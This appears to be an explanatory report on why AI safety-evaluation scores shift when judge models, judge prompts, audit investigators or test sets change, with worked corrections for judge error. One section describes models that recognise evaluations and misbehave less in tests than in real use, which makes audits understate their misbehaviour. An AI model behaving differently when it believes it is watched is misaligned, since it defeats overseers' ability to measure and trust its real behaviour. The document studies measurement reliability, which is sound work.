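Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the usual safety tests. Evaluators measure harmful compliance by sending a model harmful requests and counting the responses that help with the harm. They also count how often the model refuses requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, which measures over-refusal. Anthropic's tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Sonnet 5 gave a harmless response to 96.65% of the harmful requests and refused 0.59% of the benign ones.

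Tests with longer conversations need another model to play the user. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of the user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method of auditing models for misaligned behaviour, describes 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, but also makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls and can rewind or restart the conversation. A separate judge scores about 30 kinds of behaviour. The scores depend on the tested model, but also on the investigator and the judge, either of which a developer may replace between releases.

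### Five new versions of an essay judge

Some of the most careful evidence on judge versions comes from school essays rather than safety tests. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit whose hypotheses were fixed before data collection. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer models, each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The agreement statistic in the table equals 1 when a judge and the human markers agree perfectly.

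| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in the average score are larger than chance would explain. The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one model family. Sonnet 4.5 scored more leniently than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored more strictly than both.

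Sunkavalli had expected the scores to shift while agreement stayed within 0.02 of its old value. No pair passed this equivalence test, and agreement clearly changed in four of the five. Someone who monitored only agreement would notice the larger changes of judge but would not learn the size or direction of the shift. Correlation is even less informative. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, although the strictest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's.

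A labelled sample corrected the average well. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils would have appeared to get 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard error of 6.6. The correction helped individual scores much less. Across the panel, correcting with a constant offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and a straight line reduced it to 154. An equipercentile curve reduced it only to 178, because 100 essays are too few to fit the curve.

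These data are essays, and 133 points out of 1,000 cannot be converted into points on a harmful-response rate. All the judges also ran on one hosting platform, so changes in how the platform served the models may have contributed to the shifts.

A new version of a judge can also fail in a way that no correction can repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5, a difference that an offset can largely correct. Mistral Small 3.2, however, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a different and relevant justification for each, so an evaluator who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating a judge if its average score has moved, rescoring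 everything if the order has changed, and withholding the judge if its scores no longer separate good work from bad. They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which case applies.

### The same answers under twelve judge prompts

The most detailed evidence on safety judges concerns the wording of their instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the stored answers under 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of answers it judged harmful.

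| Model tested | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Applying the same offset to every model's score would not correct these differences. Half of the prompts have the judge check an answer claim by claim, and the other half have it give an overall verdict. Switching from the first kind to the second raises DeepSeek V3's average harmful rate from about 23% to 30%, but lowers MiniMax M2's from 2.8% to 0.4%.

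Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their combined harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. The other six categories together could move it by less than 3. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is large relative to its average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was most accurate.

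Zhang also compared three judge models. GLM-5 may be more lenient than Sonnet 4.6, even though it labelled more answers harmful on average (14.2% against 7.9%), because the two judges were given different prompts. With the wordings used for GLM-5, Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 17% of the answers harmful in the main experiment.

In other studies, a change of judge model mattered much less. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o grade the same 250 responses. One judge rated 21 unsafe and the other 19. They disagreed on 12, but the disagreements nearly cancelled in the total. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that, across 140 responses, two judges agreed 94.9% of the time on whether a model had complied but only 41.3% of the time on the score for refusal. A yes-or-no verdict may therefore change less than a graded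 score when the judge changes.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a safety method with four judges, whose estimates of harmful compliance ranged from 1.96% to 2.82%. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the highest estimate is 44% above the lowest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. All these studies compare different judges or prompts, so they do not show how far a routine upgrade of one safety judge would move a score.

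### Regrading stored outputs

An evaluator who has kept the old models' outputs can regrade them with the new judge rather than estimate that shift. Terminal-Bench's maintainers similarly run a new verifier on stored files. Every score then comes from the same judge, and each model gets its own offset. Evaluators must therefore store whole conversations, including tool results, and record the judge's version, prompt and settings with every score.

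Regrading a large archive can be expensive, but comparing models often requires regrading only part of it. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring What Matters* that if two models give the same response to a prompt, its score cancels when one model's average is subtracted from the other's. Many refusals are short and formulaic, so this could save a good deal of regrading in safety tests.

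The new judge may also be unable to grade some responses. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter stopped a judge from scoring four of about 3,000 ordinary responses. A safety archive contains far more material that could trigger such a filter. If the missing scores are mostly for harmful responses, leaving them out makes the old models look safer than they were.

Even when the same judge grades every output, its errors can differ from model to model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts on software repairs by 35 coding agents with the results of automated tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed repairs as correct (an average rank correlation of 0.82). In one upgrade, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. A similar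 bias could arise in safety tests if newer models phrase harmful help more carefully. Regrading would remove the change of judge from the record but not this bias.

Regrading stored sessions cannot correct for a change in the model that plays the user or the investigator, because that model's messages affect what the tested model does next. Suppose an audit found misaligned behaviour in 4% of an old model's sessions, and the developer then replaces both the judge and the investigator. The new judge finds the behaviour in 5.5% of the stored sessions, so the change of judge adds 1.5 points. When the new investigator runs fresh sessions with the old model, the rate rises to 8%, so the change of investigator adds another 2.5 points. If the developer no longer has the old model, it cannot run those fresh sessions, and it could not tell whether a new model's rate of 8% was due to worse behaviour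 or to an investigator that is better at provoking it.

### A behaviour in one response out of a hundred

When nobody kept the old outputs, evaluators can try to correct the old rate using what they know about the old judge's errors. Suppose that 1% of a model's 10,000 responses are harmful. The old judge flags 90% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The new judge has the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

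| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 100 harmful responses | 90 | 90 |
| Flags among the 9,900 harmless responses | 99 | 20 |
| Reported rate | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The reported rate of harmful responses falls by about 40% when the judge changes, although the model is the same. More than half of the old judge's flags were false alarms, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

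Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This gives (1.89% − 1%)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 1% for the old judge and (1.098% − 0.2%)/(0.90 − 0.002) = 1% for the new one.

In practice, the error rates are estimates from a sample of responses that people have labelled. If *p* is the reported rate from *n* responses, θ the corrected rate, *f* the false-positive rate from *m*₀ harmless responses, and *s* the sensitivity from *m*₁ harmful ones, the standard error is

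√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁]/(*s* − *f*).

With labels for 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses, this is 0.38 points for the old judge and 0.20 for the new one. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.8% with the old judge and from about 0.6% to 1.4% with the new one. If a new model's true rate were 2%, twice the old model's, a comparison across the change of judge would miss the difference about two times in five.

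Most of the old judge's uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Among 1,000 harmless responses, the old judge is expected to raise ten false alarms and the new one two. The formula for the standard error is rough with counts this small, so Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each part of the labelled sample.

If people instead check all 189 responses that the old judge flagged and a random 1,000 of those it did not, the estimate is much more precise for about the same work. The standard error falls from 0.38 points to about 0.14. The first group gives the number of harmful responses that the judge caught, and the second gives an estimate of how many it missed. But this method requires the model's own outputs, and an evaluator who still has those can also regrade them.

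Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if a judge's accuracy differs between two models, correcting both with one labelled sample can reverse their apparent order while the interval stays narrow. Li found that using an old agent's error rates to correct a new agent's score raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In the example above, suppose a new model's true rate is still 1%, but the old judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless responses instead of 1%. The new model's reported rate is then 2.9%, and correcting it with the old model's error rates gives 2.1%, so the new model seems twice as harmful as its predecessor.

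Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows how such a difference could arise. It reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% without a system prompt, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap comes from requests about illegal drugs. The new model tended to refuse these requests but then give detailed advice on reducing harm. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Whether these flags are errors depends on the policy, so people would have to settle that before labelling a sample.

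### Revised tests in two system cards

Anthropic changed safety tests in both of these cards, and each time reported some earlier models' results on the revised version. For Sonnet 5, in June 2026, it substantially rewrote its test of requests to track or spy on people, and warned that earlier models' scores might differ from those in older cards. It gave no scores on the new version for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had withdrawn them after a US government export-control directive.

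When evaluating Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic revised a test in which one model tries to get another to help with cyberattacks. It removed two tasks, added seven, improved the isolation of the test environment, replaced one grader with a newer model, and set the number of runs at eight per model. It then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These four scores can be compared with one another, but because Anthropic made these changes together, the rerun alone cannot show how much of any shift from earlier scores came from the new grader.

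The same card has a new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each. The test now counts partial help as harmful. Regrading stored conversations from the old test would show the effect of the stricter rule, but the new scenarios require new conversations.

Scores can also change between cards without a major revision. Fable 5's harmless-response rate on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, is 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card, so the share of harmful responses fell by more than two thirds. In both cards, Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. But Fable 5's score without a system prompt is 96.94% in both, and a new judge or new questions would probably have changed that too. A different system prompt on claude.ai is a more likely cause. If so, the change is a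 real improvement in the product, not a break to correct.

### Harder tests and models that recognise them

Safety teams have to revise their tests as new threats appear and models learn to handle the old ones. How they choose the new scenarios can bias comparisons between models, even if they run every model again. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails 50 of 1,000 trial scenarios, with 25 failures in common. If the team builds its new test from the 50 scenarios that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one only half. The new model appears much safer only because the team chose scenarios that the old model had failed. Choosing scenarios without looking at either model's results avoids this bias.

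Safety scores can also differ because some models recognise more of the tests than others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it was being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, the effects on its behaviour seem modest. But suppose two models misbehave in 2% of situations that seem real and never in situations that they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 10% of an audit's scenarios and the newer one 60%, the audit will measure misbehaviour rates of 1.8% and 0.8%, although the two behave identically in real use.

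Regrading cannot correct this, because the judge would be right about what happened in both sets of conversations. A more realistic audit would help, but it would change the two models' scores unequally. If neither model recognised the new scenarios, the older model's rate would rise by 0.2 points and the newer one's by 1.2. An evaluator who measured the offset on the older model and applied it to the newer one would miss most of the newer model's rise.

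### Adjusted scores near a limit

When a judge changes, a limit on the judge's output changes its meaning. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the judge flags less than 1.5% of its responses. With the old judge in the example, a reported rate of 1.5% corresponds to a true rate of harmful responses of about 0.6%. With the new judge, it corresponds to about 1.4%. If the developer switches to the better judge and keeps the 1.5% limit, a model can pass with more than twice the true rate that the limit previously allowed. The developer has to convert the limit as well as the scores, or restate it as a true rate.

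Even when the limit is set on the true rate, the error of the correction can be larger than the gap between the corrected rate and the limit. If the limit is 1.5% and a model's corrected rate is 1.2% with a standard error of 0.38 points, the 95% interval reaches almost 2%, so the developer cannot conclude that the model is within the limit. In the essay audit, errors near the threshold led to many wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on one judge's scores. After calibration on 100 essays, that share fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

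Developers should choose the correction method before they see a new model's score, because otherwise they could pick one that puts the model under the limit. They should also publish the uncorrected score. A corrected score above the limit is enough reason to test further, but developers should skip a test only if the corrected score is below the limit by clearly more than the correction's error.

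On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people.
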